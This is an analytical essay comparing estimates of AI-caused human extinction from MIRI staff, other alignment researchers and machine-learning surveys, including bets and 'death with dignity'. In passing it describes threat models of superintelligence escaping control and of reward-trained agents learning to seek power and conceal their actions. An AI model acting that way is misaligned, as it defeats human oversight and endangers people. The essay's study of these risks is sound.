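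Still, one commenter's answer to the question gave details that a p(doom) of 90 percent would not have conveyed. The commenter expected superintelligence to escape human control, and said the minimum policy was a permanent worldwide halt enforced by a military treaty between the US and China. That answer assumed human-level AI would need models many times larger than today's. If somebody could build it by adapting existing models for less than $50 million, the commenter thought perhaps no policy would be enough. Harms gives a similar answer for MIRI, saying its greatest hope is a global ban that gives alignment research time to catch up.

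### Whether 5 percent is already enough

Yudkowsky and Soares argue on their website that even a 5 percent chance of killing everyone would be far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field of AI immediately. With about 8 billion people alive, a 5 percent chance means 400 million expected deaths. If they are right, the gap between 50 and 95 percent makes little difference to what governments should do. Yudkowsky and Soares don't vouch for the figures they collected from other researchers, but they ask readers to treat them as reports of an emergency.

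Some people with much lower estimates partly agree. One critic of Yudkowsky's arguments, who puts doom at 5 to 10 percent, wrote that the gap between that estimate and one above 50 percent doesn't obviously lead to major policy differences. The critic who arrived at 2.6 percent called even that level of risk insane and wanted the world to do much more about it, but put more hope in alignment research and objected to the idea that everything except a ban is futile.

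Shapira defends p(doom) by pointing to extreme answers. He accepts that arguing over 30 or 70 percent would be a waste of time if everyone were between 10 and 90 percent. But more than a third of his guests either get stuck on whether such a probability makes sense or give a figure he considers crazy, such as 0.1 percent, and he finds that the policies they favor often follow from their answer. In a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark, who gave more than 90 percent, and the policy analyst Dean Ball, who gave less than 0.1 percent, Shapira thought those two numbers explained most of their disagreement about policy.

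They may explain less than he thinks. Someone who distrusts regulation may be more inclined to believe that AI is safe, in which case their view on policy shapes their number. Even so, a listener can quickly use the number to decide what kind of conversation to have. *In partial defence of p(doom)*, whose author is at about 80 percent, recommends asking people at AI companies for theirs. The author would explain the basic arguments to someone below 1 percent, and would talk with someone at 80 percent about what to do.

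The author also assumes that anyone below 1 percent probably doesn't know the arguments or is "maybe dumb in some ways". Thorstad is an obvious counterexample. He reviewed Carlsmith's report, wrote papers on its central argument, and puts the probability at 1 in 5 million. Treating a low number as proof of ignorance is the sort of thing Yudkowsky had in mind when he compared p(doom) to astrology. 1a3orn saw people on both sides ignoring anyone whose figure they thought was too high or too low.

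The website's 5 percent argument is strongest for someone who thinks a shutdown would remove most of the risk. If a shutdown would only lower the risk from 5 percent to 4, because other countries would carry on, the case for it would be much weaker. A government choosing between a ban and more alignment research needs to know how far each would reduce the risk, and it can't work that out from a figure of 5, 50 or 95 percent.

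## How the figures compare with those of other alignment researchers

MIRI researchers are more pessimistic than most alignment researchers elsewhere, but how much more depends on which event is being forecast. Soares puts the chance that humans won't be around in ten years at over 50 percent. Buck Shlegeris, who once worked at MIRI and now runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made statements in 2026 that imply a chance of about 9 percent at most. But Shlegeris puts the chance of an AI takeover in the same period at 35 percent, so much of their disagreement is about what an AI would do to people after taking over.

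Few researchers have given figures specific enough to compare. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, gave general doom probabilities in 2023. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who used to lead a safety team at Anthropic, did the same in 2025. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Safety Institute, gave a figure in October 2026 that is conditional on somebody building superintelligence. Christiano's newest figures come from his *personal statement on joining the openai board* (2026), and Hubinger's exact words are in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

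| Researcher | Date | Event | Condition | Deadline | Probability | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 2023 | Most humans die | Somebody builds powerful AI | 10 years later | 20% | 1 to 4 |
| Christiano | 2023 | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future | Somebody builds powerful AI | 10 years later | 46% | 1 to 1.2 |
| Christiano | 2023 | AI takeover | None stated | None stated | 22% | 1 to 3.5 |
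| Kokotajlo | 2023 | "AI doom" | None stated | None stated | 70% | 2.3 to 1 |
| Hendrycks | 2023 | Doom | None stated | None stated | over 80% | over 4 to 1 |
| Leike | 2023 | Doom | None stated | None stated | 10–90% | 1 to 9 up to 9 to 1 |
| Andrew Critch (formerly MIRI) | 2024 | Doom | None stated | None stated | 85% | 5.7 to 1 |
| Kokotajlo | 2025 | Doom | None stated | None stated | 70–80% | 2.3 to 1 up to 4 to 1 |
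| Duvenaud | 2025 | Doom | None stated | None stated | 85% | 5.7 to 1 |
| Shlegeris (formerly MIRI) | 2026 | AI takeover | None | 10 years | 35% | 1 to 1.9 |
| Christiano | September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | None | 1 year | 4% | 1 to 24 |
| Christiano | September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | None | 3 years | 15% | 1 to 5.7 |
| Hubinger (formerly MIRI) | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | None stated | 10 years | over 10% | over 1 to 9 |
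| Irving | October 2026 | Doom | Somebody builds superintelligence | None stated | 50% | 1 to 1 |

Since these researchers gave their 2023 figures, companies have built AI agents that can do a day or more of skilled work, and the researchers may have changed their minds.

Every figure of 70 percent or more in the table is for "doom" in general, with no condition or deadline. These figures look most like MIRI's, but they are also the hardest to compare with any others. Leike's range of 10 to 90 percent is so wide that it hardly conflicts with anyone else's estimate. The odds at the top of the range are 81 times the odds at the bottom. The range came from an interviewer, who gave it as his own figure, and Leike answered that he would probably give the same one.

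Five of the six 2023 entries, all except Christiano's 22 percent, also appear in the list of quotations that Yudkowsky and Soares compiled for the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Everyone they quote signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk, so the list excludes well-known sceptics such as Yann LeCun, who thinks doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios. They quote Hinton's 2024 remark that the risk is "more than 50 percent" and note that this was his personal estimate, but they omit the 10 to 20 percent he gave in the same talk after taking other experts' opinions into account.

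Yudkowsky and Soares's list includes people who disagree with them, such as Bengio, Krakovna and Christiano, who each gave a figure of about 20 percent. The list is a fair source for what each person said, but its average would not represent the opinion of the field.

### Matching the event and the condition

Soares and Kokotajlo both answered Carlsmith's questions, so their totals of 77 and 65 percent refer to the same event and deadline. Other pairs of estimates are less directly comparable.

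| Claim | MIRI | Elsewhere | MIRI odds divided by the other odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's catastrophe by 2070 | Soares, 77% | Kokotajlo, 65% | 1.8 |
| Misaligned AI ruins the future | Median of five survey answers (2021), 70% | Christiano on AI takeover (2023), 22% | 8 |
| Everyone is dead within ten years | Soares, over 50% | Hubinger, over 10% | 9 |
| Doom if somebody builds superintelligence | Stewart, over 90% | Irving, 50% | 9 |

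The second row uses Christiano's 22 percent for AI takeover. His 46 percent sounds closer to the survey's broad wording, and would make the ratio less than 3 instead of 8. But it also includes 9 points for extinction by other routes, such as a more destructive war, and 15 for humanity ruining its future in some other way during a period of rapid change, perhaps by driving itself crazy or creating a permanent dystopia. The survey's misalignment question leaves out much of what those 24 points cover.

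The last row is only a rough match. Stewart assumed that a superintelligence built with current methods would appear tomorrow, while Irving's condition allows for better methods by the time somebody builds one. If Irving had made Stewart's assumption, he would presumably have given more than 50 percent.

Soares and Hubinger gave their ten-year figures for the end of humanity within about a month of each other. Both figures are minimums, so the gap between their actual estimates could be small or large. Soares's odds would be less than 3 times Hubinger's if their estimates were 55 and 30 percent, but more than 70 times Hubinger's if they were 90 and 11 percent.

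Shlegeris's answers help to explain where the gap comes from. He wrote that he mostly agrees with Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague at Redwood, about what would follow an AI takeover. Greenblatt's guess is that around half of the people then alive would die, and that there is a 25 percent chance of literal extinction within 300 years. Combining this with Shlegeris's 35 percent for a takeover in the next ten years gives

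0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 0.09, or 9 percent.

The chance of extinction within those ten years must be lower, because Greenblatt expects most of the deaths to occur within a few years of a takeover but thinks full extinction could take much longer.

Soares's odds of extinction are therefore at least ten times those implied by Shlegeris's statements. But if Soares thinks a hostile AI that took over would almost certainly kill everyone, his probability of a takeover within ten years is also a little over 50 percent, which makes his odds of a takeover only about twice Shlegeris's. The rest of the gap would then come from how likely each thinks people are to survive a takeover.

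Christiano was similarly hopeful about survival in 2023. He gave a 22% probability to AI takeover, and 11% to a takeover in which most humans die within ten years of powerful AI. He thought survival depends mainly on whether AI systems care about humans even a little, which he found plausible partly because they might pick up some ordinary morality. Yudkowsky and Soares instead expect AI systems to end up with strange drives that include no concern for people.

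This disagreement matters a great deal for predicting whether people will survive, but perhaps less for deciding what to work on. Christiano wrote that it matters whether the chance of everyone dying is 10, 50 or 90 percent, but that it made little difference to his own priorities. A world run by AI systems that care very little about people would be bad for people even if it didn't kill everyone.

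### How much of the gap is about fixing the problem in time

For years, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how hard alignment is. A commenter on Christiano's 2026 statement remembered them as the field's two main thought leaders. In the commenter's account, Yudkowsky argued that the field needed new theoretical foundations, while Christiano argued that people had a reasonable chance of aligning AI built with ordinary methods.

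Christiano's conditional claim is now much closer to MIRI's. He expects humanity to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if anyone builds it without more robust alignment. He thinks fully automated AI research could begin within several months to several years, and might then produce more algorithmic progress in six months than the field has made in nearly a decade. He also notes that companies train AI agents to maximize reward, which could teach the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. Recent incidents suggest to him that this danger is no longer just theoretical.

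MIRI's claim has almost the same condition but a worse outcome, since Christiano says only that most people could die.

We can use Christiano's 15 percent for the next three years to estimate how much the remaining disagreement about the conditional claim matters. Suppose nearly all of that risk comes from somebody building superintelligence without more robust alignment. "Expect" has to mean at least 50 percent, so the highest probability he could be giving to somebody doing this within three years is

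0.15 / 0.50 = 0.30, or 30 percent.

If he replaced his 50 percent with Soares's 95, his three-year risk would rise to

0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285, or 28.5 percent.

So adopting MIRI's conditional figure could at most roughly double Christiano's estimate. If "expect" means 90 percent, the estimate would hardly change. On his numbers, most of the chance of avoiding disaster by 2029 comes from nobody having built such a system by then, because progress was slower or because people had improved alignment or held back.

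This still doesn't tell us how much more confident Christiano is than MIRI that people will fix the problem. Three years is a short deadline, and nobody at MIRI has given a figure for it. His two numbers imply a risk of 4 percent in the first year and about 6 percent in each of the next two. If the risk then stayed at 6 percent a year, the total after ten years would be

1 − 0.85 × 0.94⁷ ≈ 0.45, or 45 percent.

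That figure is not far below Soares's "more than 50", although Soares meant everyone being gone and Christiano meant losing control. Christiano hasn't made this forecast, and he may well expect the danger to fall once the world gets through the first period of very rapid progress or agrees on international rules. The calculation shows only that a 15 percent risk over three years is compatible with a wide range of views about the next ten.

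An exchange from 2023 shows more clearly how the two sides differed on the technical problem itself. Someone who leaned towards MIRI's view put the risk at over 95 percent if governments and companies failed to respond effectively. Christiano gave a 50 percent chance that AI systems built by humans would take over if nobody tried to prevent it, compared with 15 percent given the efforts he expected. He called this a real disagreement, because he had very little idea how serious the problem would be and little sympathy for confidence in either direction. If the lack of effort continued indefinitely, he thought a takeover was 80 to 90 percent likely eventually, which is close to MIRI's range. However, he warned that "no effort" was such an unnatural assumption that the answer depended on exactly how it was defined.

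Some people in the field thought that Christiano's seat on the OpenAI board had softened his language in 2026. One commenter wanted readers to work out what he would have written if he weren't a director, while another thought his statement was stark compared with what he had written before. If he did hold back, the gap between his view and MIRI's is smaller than the gap between their numbers. He says he uses the numbers to communicate roughly how big he thinks the problem is, and that he has no model that produces precise estimates.

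### People who used to work at MIRI

The figures from former MIRI researchers are interesting because these researchers know the institute's arguments well and no longer have colleagues there to agree with. Their opinions differ. Critch, a former research fellow, told Shapira in 2024 that his p(doom) was 85 percent, higher than the single figure of 75 percent that Stewart later gave the same host while working at MIRI. Hubinger and Shlegeris gave much lower numbers for more specific events.

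Hubinger posted his figure of over 10 percent in support of Coxon. In the same post, according to Axios, he said that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan to align superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. Someone who believes that and thinks superintelligence may arrive within ten years could easily give a figure far above 10 percent. Hubinger didn't say what keeps his figure near 10, but he must expect either that somebody will find a plan in time, that a superintelligence built without one might not kill everyone, or that superintelligence may take longer than a decade to build.

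His employer also makes the figure harder to interpret. Axios reported that critics think companies such as Anthropic exaggerate the danger of their products to raise their valuations and attract favourable regulation. Coxon accused the companies of the opposite, saying that many executives and senior researchers speak more mildly in public than in private. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on overseeing AI systems more capable than their supervisors, said that more senior employees there are generally more worried. If Coxon and Marks are right, "over 10 percent" may be a cautious way of stating a higher estimate.

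Lower estimates from three people who left MIRI are too little evidence to 
show that its culture keeps estimates high. Researchers who were never convinced by the strongest forms of the argument may have been the most likely to take a job at Anthropic or Redwood, where the work makes sense only if it has a decent chance of helping.

### The 2022 argument about a MIRI cluster

Commenters on the forum LessWrong argued in 2022 about whether near-certainty of doom was specific to MIRI. One wrote that this view came largely from Yudkowsky and "some MIRI people", and that most alignment researchers at organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and CHAI disagreed. The commenter also described a cluster of people who put the chance of success at around 1 percent, and thought many of them were deferring to Yudkowsky without good enough reasons of their own.

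The commenter also made a technical argument. Other researchers thought people had a good chance of controlling advanced AI by having AI systems compete for reward, with each helping humans check the others' work. Even if this didn't work forever, it might last long enough for AI to help develop better methods. For a disaster to happen, a hostile AI would have to outwit people, and all the safety improvements earlier AI had made possible would have to fail too. Soares would probably answer that these failures are closely linked, as he said of Carlsmith's premises.

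In reply, another commenter described a recent lunch for people who put the probability of doom above 75 percent. Ten to fifteen people came, including at least one each from FHI, DeepMind and CHAI. The commenter added that many of the guests had worked for MIRI or had some other contact with it.

The lunch shows that very high estimates weren't confined to MIRI's staff, but it is weak evidence against the original claim. Because it was held for pessimists, it doesn't show how common they are. The threshold was also too low to test a claim about near-certainty. It was a 75 percent chance of doom, or odds of 3 to 1, while the first commenter had in mind a 1 percent chance of success, which puts the odds of doom at 99 to 1.

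Through their contact with MIRI, the guests may have come to defer to Yudkowsky, or they may have heard his arguments at length and found them good. The anonymous professor who gave 85 percent for permanent disempowerment by 2100 told AI Impacts that the beliefs of other accomplished people were one reason to take the risk seriously, alongside a good record of personal predictions and the weakness of the counterarguments. So deference, or something like it, influences some high estimates. But the professor's argument was quite unlike MIRI's main one. Unless a permanent totalitarian state stops all change, the professor expects competition and rapid change to turn our descendants into something alien, and thinks AI will mostly speed this up.

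A third participant in the 2022 argument guessed that about 35 percent of people working full-time on alignment because of existential risk would put the probability of doom above 80 percent. A fourth offered to bet at 2 to 1 that the share was lower, depending on whom a survey included. The year before, this person had offered Bensinger a bet on a similar claim. That offer led to the 2021 survey, and the person would have won the bet. Of the 27 technical safety researchers in that survey, 3 (11 percent) gave a probability above 80 percent.

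Newer evidence also favours the person offering the bet. In February 2026, 59 people invited to a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median estimate was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent. Nine people, or 15 percent, answered 70 percent or more, and nobody answered above 95 percent. Even if all nine answered above 80 percent, the survey would have needed about 18 more people with answers that high for their share to reach 35 percent.

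That is possible, because the summit wasn't a neutral sample. Commenters complained that the organisers had mostly invited people from one part of the field, and one of them named MIRI's circle among several groups with different outlooks. An attendee thought that about half of those groups were reasonably well represented. The 59 also included only respondents who had agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. Still, the results suggest that the first commenter was right that near-certainty is rare elsewhere, and that the lunch host's guests belonged to a sizeable minority with high but less extreme estimates.

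### Machine-learning researchers in general

Most people who build AI don't work on alignment, and their estimates are lower still. Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, her team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 responded, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The median answer to each question about extinction or a similarly bad outcome was 5 or 10 percent.

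The median of 5 percent in Grace's survey is odds of 1 to 19. Stewart's overall range of 60 to 90 percent is odds of 1.5 to 1 up to 9 to 1, roughly 30 to 170 times as high. The real gap is probably larger, because Stewart was talking about AI killing everyone, while Grace's questions also counted permanent disempowerment. The 2026 summit survey used wording close to Grace's, and its median of 25 percent is odds of 1 to 3, about six times those of the typical machine-learning researcher.

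One reason for this difference is that people who think AI might kill everyone are more likely to go into alignment, while those who don't are more likely to stay in ordinary AI research. This selection effect is probably stronger at MIRI because its leaders have said openly for years that they expect disaster.

Knowledge could also explain some of the difference. Only about 10 percent of Grace's respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, while alignment researchers think about them for a living. But AI Impacts found that people who had thought about the subject a lot gave probabilities similar to, or only somewhat higher than, those of people who had thought about it less. Respondents who had thought about it little or very little had a median of 5 percent, the same as everyone else. Thinking about the subject doesn't seem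 to be enough to bring AI researchers close to MIRI's numbers, though few of them can have spent as long on the arguments as someone at MIRI.

In the 2022 survey, the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, but 48 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance, so the low median doesn't mean that most AI researchers dismiss the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares begin their list of quotations with the 48 percent figure. Both figures are accurate, and a writer can make the same researchers sound alarmed or calm by choosing between them.

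Critics have suggested that worried people were more likely to take part, which would make the medians too high. Grace's team tried to prevent this by paying respondents and by describing the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress. In 2022 Grace also tried different affiliations and logos, including MIRI's, and saw no clear effect on the response rate. Respondents with little interest in the subject gave the same median, which is the best evidence that enthusiasts didn't produce the result.

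The answers also depend on how the question is framed. In 2023, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment from AI advances of any kind was 5 percent, but the median was 10 percent when the question covered only cases caused by humans being unable to control advanced AI. The narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it. Different people answered the two versions, so no one contradicted themselves, but naming a specific cause seems to have made disaster feel more likely.

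The format can matter far more than that. In another study, which AI Impacts discusses, people saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Grace doubts that respondents who gave the 5 percent median believe in such tiny probabilities, because somebody who believed 0.0001 percent and wanted to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. That is a good argument about the typical respondent, but an effect of that size would be much bigger than the gap between machine-learning researchers and MIRI.

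The results of the 2024 survey could show whether the median moved after ChatGPT became an everyday tool. AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, asked Effective Altruism Forum readers for newer surveys with similar findings. Grace replied in July 2025 that the 2024 results should be out soon.

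## What was on record in 2017 and how the figures changed by 2025

It is hard to tell whether MIRI's own figures rose over these years, because the best-known items from 2017 don't include a doom probability from anyone there. They are Yudkowsky's $100 bet and Bensinger's forecast of what researchers at several organisations would answer if asked. Explicit figures became much more common after 2020. But Soares seems to have been about as pessimistic in 2014 as in 2025, and the largest change Yudkowsky has described came before April 2022.

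### A $100 bet on the end of the world

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI hadn't ended the world by January 1, 2030. Caplan had to pay first because Yudkowsky couldn't collect winnings if the world ended.

The terms define the end of the world narrowly. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface, even if AI has taken over. He also wins if someone deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world, but not if someone builds one and releases it without controlling it.

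The bet implies a minimum probability, which depends on interest rates. If *r* is the real interest rate, meaning interest on top of inflation, then $200 due in 13 years is worth 200/(1 + *r*)¹³ today. If *p* is Yudkowsky's probability that AI ends the world in time, his expected cost is that amount multiplied by 1 − *p*. He breaks even when the cost equals the $100 he received, which gives

*p* = 1 − 0.5(1 + *r*)¹³.

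The result is 50 percent if the real interest rate is zero, about 35 percent if it is 2 percent, and about 6 percent if it is 5 percent. The result falls to zero at an interest rate of 5.5 percent, because $100 in savings would double by 2030 anyway. Caplan therefore called the wager mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5 percent.

Someone at 60 percent and someone at 99 percent would both have been happy to take Yudkowsky's side, so the bet isn't evidence that his estimate was near 90 percent. Even the minimum estimate implied by the bet is doubtful. The economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody has to repay a mortgage if the world ends. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed elsewhere at a real rate below 5.5 percent, that would have been a better deal whatever he thought about AI. Other readers wondered whether anyone would remember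 to settle the bet, or whether Yudkowsky would default. A 10 percent chance of not having to pay even if the world survived would lower the break-even probability at 2 percent interest from 35 to 28 percent.

Yudkowsky said the bet didn't necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars, on the Go match between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol and on the presidential election, while Caplan kept winning. He joked that he wanted to use Caplan's luck to save the world. But he added that people might draw conclusions from his intuition that getting past 2030 was "the most I could reasonably ask".

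The bet also has a deadline, so someone certain that AI will kill everyone in 2045 should expect to lose it. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reports that the institute's researchers had no consensus on timing, but that their combined estimate gave a "medium-to-high probability" to nobody having developed AGI by 2035. If that means at least 50 percent, a researcher who shared this estimate would have put the probability of doom by 2030 below 50 percent, even if sure that AGI would be fatal. Yudkowsky may have expected AGI sooner than his colleagues. In late 2021 he wrote that his behaviour seemed to imply a median date well before 2050, which is still compatible with doom coming after 2030.

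An older, smaller bet is closer to what people usually mean by a high p(doom). One of Caplan's readers said he paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and that Yudkowsky would owe him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody creates an unaligned superintelligence and the world survives. Ignoring interest, this is a good bet for Yudkowsky only if the chance of both is below 1 percent. If he thought there was a 50 percent chance of somebody creating such a system, he would have to put the chance of the world surviving it below 2 percent. However, he may not have thought hard about a $10 bet, and the bet leaves out the chance that researchers solve alignment first.

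According to Caplan, nobody else accepted the terms of the 2017 bet for nine years. Caplan (2026) then announced in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that he had paid Greg Colburn $250 for a promise of $500, adjusted for inflation, due on the same date as in the 2017 bet. With just under four years to go, Colburn's break-even probability is about 46 percent at 2 percent interest and 39 percent at 5 percent. He is in effect borrowing at a real interest rate of about 19 percent a year, so his acceptance is much better evidence of a high estimate than Yudkowsky's was.

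Caplan also argues that people who really believed in doom would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years. But someone who puts the chance of doom within a decade at 50 percent still has an even chance of having to repay the money.

### Bensinger's forecast about other researchers

In September 2017 Bensinger predicted that at least 80 percent of the AI safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind would see more than a 10 percent chance that the future will permanently lose much of its value because researchers fail to solve one or more technical safety problems. He had reached this forecast in private discussions, including with a researcher outside MIRI whom he trusted.

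We can learn little about MIRI from this, because 10 percent is a low threshold for people who work there. The forecast would fit equally well if everyone at the institute answered 15 percent or if everyone answered 99 percent.

Bensinger tested the original claim with his 2021 survey, whose research question he considered reasonably close to it. Nineteen respondents named one of the five organisations and said they worked on technical safety or strategy. Eleven of them (58 percent) gave an answer above 10 percent, as did ten of the 15 who did technical work (67 percent). All five MIRI respondents were in both groups and answered above 10 percent, so without them the shares fall to 6 of 14 and 5 of 10.

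Chance alone probably doesn't explain the miss. If 80 percent of researchers had held this view in 2021, a random group of 19 would include 11 or fewer of them only about 2 percent of the time. But the respondents weren't a random group, and none of them named DeepMind.

Bensinger thought the field had probably changed since 2017, but he also said the result cast some doubt on his original forecast and that he should have hedged more when repeating it. The person who had offered to bet against him thought the forecast had been wrong in 2017 too, but was less confident about that. MIRI's leaders became more worried, but if Bensinger is right that the field changed, either safety researchers outside MIRI became less worried between 2017 and 2021 or less worried people joined them.

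Also in 2017, 80,000 Hours put the risk of a severe, possibly existential, catastrophe from machine intelligence at between 1 and 10 percent over the next century. Bensinger objected that this range excluded what he believed most specialists thought. The gap was larger than it appeared because the 80,000 Hours estimate included severe catastrophes that weren't existential. He argued that uncertainty about AI justified a wider range, not optimism.

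One commenter replied that an outsider could reasonably give a lower estimate to correct for worried people being more likely to become specialists. But the commenter admitted that if some people notice a real danger sooner, they will enter the field first and their estimates will be better than other people's.

Bensinger also suspected that people in effective altruism gave low figures in public to avoid sounding alarmist. He cited Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who in 2016 gave at least a 10 percent chance that transformative AI (AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution) would arrive within 20 years. Karnofsky didn't give an upper limit, so readers learned only the bottom of his range. If such understatement was common, some of the later rise in published figures came from people saying what they already believed.

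### Soares in 2014 and 2015

In 2014, before the Caplan bet, the Financial Times reported that Soares saw only a 5 percent chance of people programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. If failing to do so means doom, that is a 95 percent chance of doom, the same figure he gave The Times in 2025.

Soares was more hopeful for at least part of the time in between. Bensinger later wrote that Soares had put humanity's chance of success at 10 percent or more for a while after a conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015. Soares had liked the cooperative spirit there and thought some key people understood the problem well. He became more pessimistic again when the political situation got worse and he decided that those people understood the problem less well than he had thought.

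Even in June 2015, a few months after the conference, Soares told Effective Altruism Forum readers that the default path led "almost entirely" to unfriendly AI. He could see no way to avoid that outcome unless somebody built aligned AI or countries cooperated on a very large scale. Presumably he still gave at least a 10 percent chance that one of these would work, so his figure for the default path could have been close to 100 percent while his overall figure was no higher than 90.

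A questioner in the same session recalled Yudkowsky arguing that MIRI had a "medium" probability of success. Someone asked for an update when MIRI (2016) took questions the following year, and Soares replied that the strategy hadn't changed much and that a colleague had made serious progress on two or possibly three of the big open problems. This sounds much more hopeful than his 2021 review of Carlsmith's report. But "success" here meant MIRI's own, and humanity could survive without it if somebody else solved alignment.

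MIRI's 2017 strategy update reported that senior staff now thought AGI would probably come sooner than they had expected, partly because AlphaGo had beaten the best Go players without any new conceptual breakthrough. An earlier arrival raises the chance of doom by any fixed date, even for someone whose views on alignment stay the same.

### "Death with dignity"

On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve alignment, and that doubling its chances of survival would "only take them from 0% to 0%".

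He can't have meant exactly zero, because he measured dignity by humanity's log-odds of survival. A project that doubles the odds adds one bit of dignity, but doubling zero would add nothing. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 percent adds about one bit, the same as going from 33 to 50 percent. Reaching even odds from 0.1 percent takes about ten doublings. If "0% to 0%" is rounded to the nearest percent, the starting chance of survival must be below 0.25 percent, since otherwise it would round to at least 1 percent after doubling.

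The post also contains the clearest statement from anyone at MIRI that their probability had changed. Yudkowsky wrote that he had fought hardest when humanity's survival probability "seemed more around the 50% range", but didn't say when that was. He later gave Roose a 99.5 percent probability of doom. A rise from 50 percent to 99.5 percent would multiply the odds of doom by 199.

Most of his reasons were about people failing to solve the problem in time. MIRI hadn't solved it, and he thought Christiano's ideas had no chance of working before DeepMind destroyed the world. He expected research on reading an AI's internal workings to produce, at best, an uncertain warning that managers would ignore. He thought that even if DeepMind and Anthropic stopped, Facebook would destroy the world about a year later.

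These reasons fit the 2008 bet. If Yudkowsky already thought that an unaligned superintelligence would almost certainly be fatal, he had grown more pessimistic by 2022 mainly because he had lost hope that people would align it or hold back from building it.

Because of the date, readers argued about how much of the post was a joke. In a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, Bensinger said the title was a joke, and so was a passage near the end suggesting that the whole post was one, but the rest was Yudkowsky's honest view. The "0%" was informal. Bensinger also denied that everyone on MIRI's research team put the chance of success below 5 percent. He cited the 2021 survey, in which three of five answers on misalignment were 70 percent or lower, and didn't think the range of views had changed much since then. So although the post is good evidence of what MIRI's leaders thought, it is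 a poor guide to the views of its staff.

Bensinger guessed that Yudkowsky and Soares had gradually gone from "really quite gloomy" to "even gloomier", and had become less sure what to do about it. He thought they had also come to believe that humanity's chances would improve if people talked more candidly. Yudkowsky made a similar point in the post, writing that he had tried for a while not to panic people and that it hadn't particularly worked.

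One reader complained that Yudkowsky had announced an extreme view without explaining what had changed his mind. Bensinger pointed to the long discussions MIRI had recently published, and argued that people shouldn't hold high estimates to a stricter standard than low ones. That general rule is fair, but it doesn't answer the complaint. The discussions explain why Yudkowsky was pessimistic in 2021, but not why he had once put the chance of survival at about 50 percent.

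### Changes in both directions after 2022

In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI wrote that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had made some of its staff more pessimistic, because it now seemed more plausible that developers could build world-destroying AI with few or no further algorithmic advances. But it added that the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously than it expected, and that the situation looked "a little less bleak" than it had a year before. In its April newsletter, MIRI (2024) likewise expressed less hope that anyone would solve alignment in time and more hope for an international agreement to halt development.

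Changes like these can raise a conditional figure while lowering the overall one. Suppose someone in 2022 gave doom a 95 percent chance if AI development continued, and gave a 2 percent chance to a lasting halt that removed the danger. Their overall figure would be

0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 0.93, or 93 percent.

If by 2024 they had raised the first number to 97 percent and the second to 7 percent, the result would be

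0.93 × 0.97 ≈ 0.90, or 90 percent.

Nobody at MIRI published both numbers for both years, so we can't tell which way the overall figures went.

Writers in 2025 disagreed about whether the pessimists had become more pessimistic. *the ai doomers are getting doomier* (2025) described Soares and Hendrycks as part of a group moving towards "a sort of fatalism", and quoted Soares as saying "We've run out of time" to put enough technological safeguards in place. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) wrote that Yudkowsky's pessimism had "remained stable" since 2022.

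Kraus seems to be right about Yudkowsky, whose 99.5 percent is close to what he wrote in 2022. It leaves slightly more chance of survival than a literal reading of "0% to 0%", though the comparison is rough because we don't know when he gave Roose the figure. Soares's remark isn't strong evidence of a change either. MIRI had been saying for more than a year that technical work probably wouldn't succeed in time, which was why it had put policy and communications first.

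### What the sequence of figures can show

| Date | Source | Figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Soares, as reported in the press | 5% chance of success | People program sufficient safeguards into advanced AI |
| January 2017 | Yudkowsky's bet | At least 6–50%, depending on interest rates | AI leaves no biological humans on Earth by 2030 |
| September 2017 | Bensinger, about five organisations | At least 80% of researchers above 10% | Unsolved technical problems ruin the future |
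| May 2021 | Five MIRI researchers | 66–98% | Misaligned AI ruins the future |
| 2021 | Soares | Over 77% | Carlsmith's catastrophe by 2070 |
| April 2022 | Yudkowsky | "0%" chance of survival | No deadline |
| 2022 | Soares | Over 90% | Ruin from misaligned AI "in our lifetimes" |
| 2025 | Soares | At least 95% | Extinction if nobody changes course |
| 2025 | Yudkowsky | 99.5% | AI kills Roose, with no stated condition |
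| 2025 | Harms | Over 80%, probably below 95% | Doom on the current trajectory |

The 10 percent figure from 2017 was a threshold that Bensinger expected other people to exceed, and the bet was about a deadline only 13 years away, so neither is a starting point for a trend that rises to 99.5 percent.

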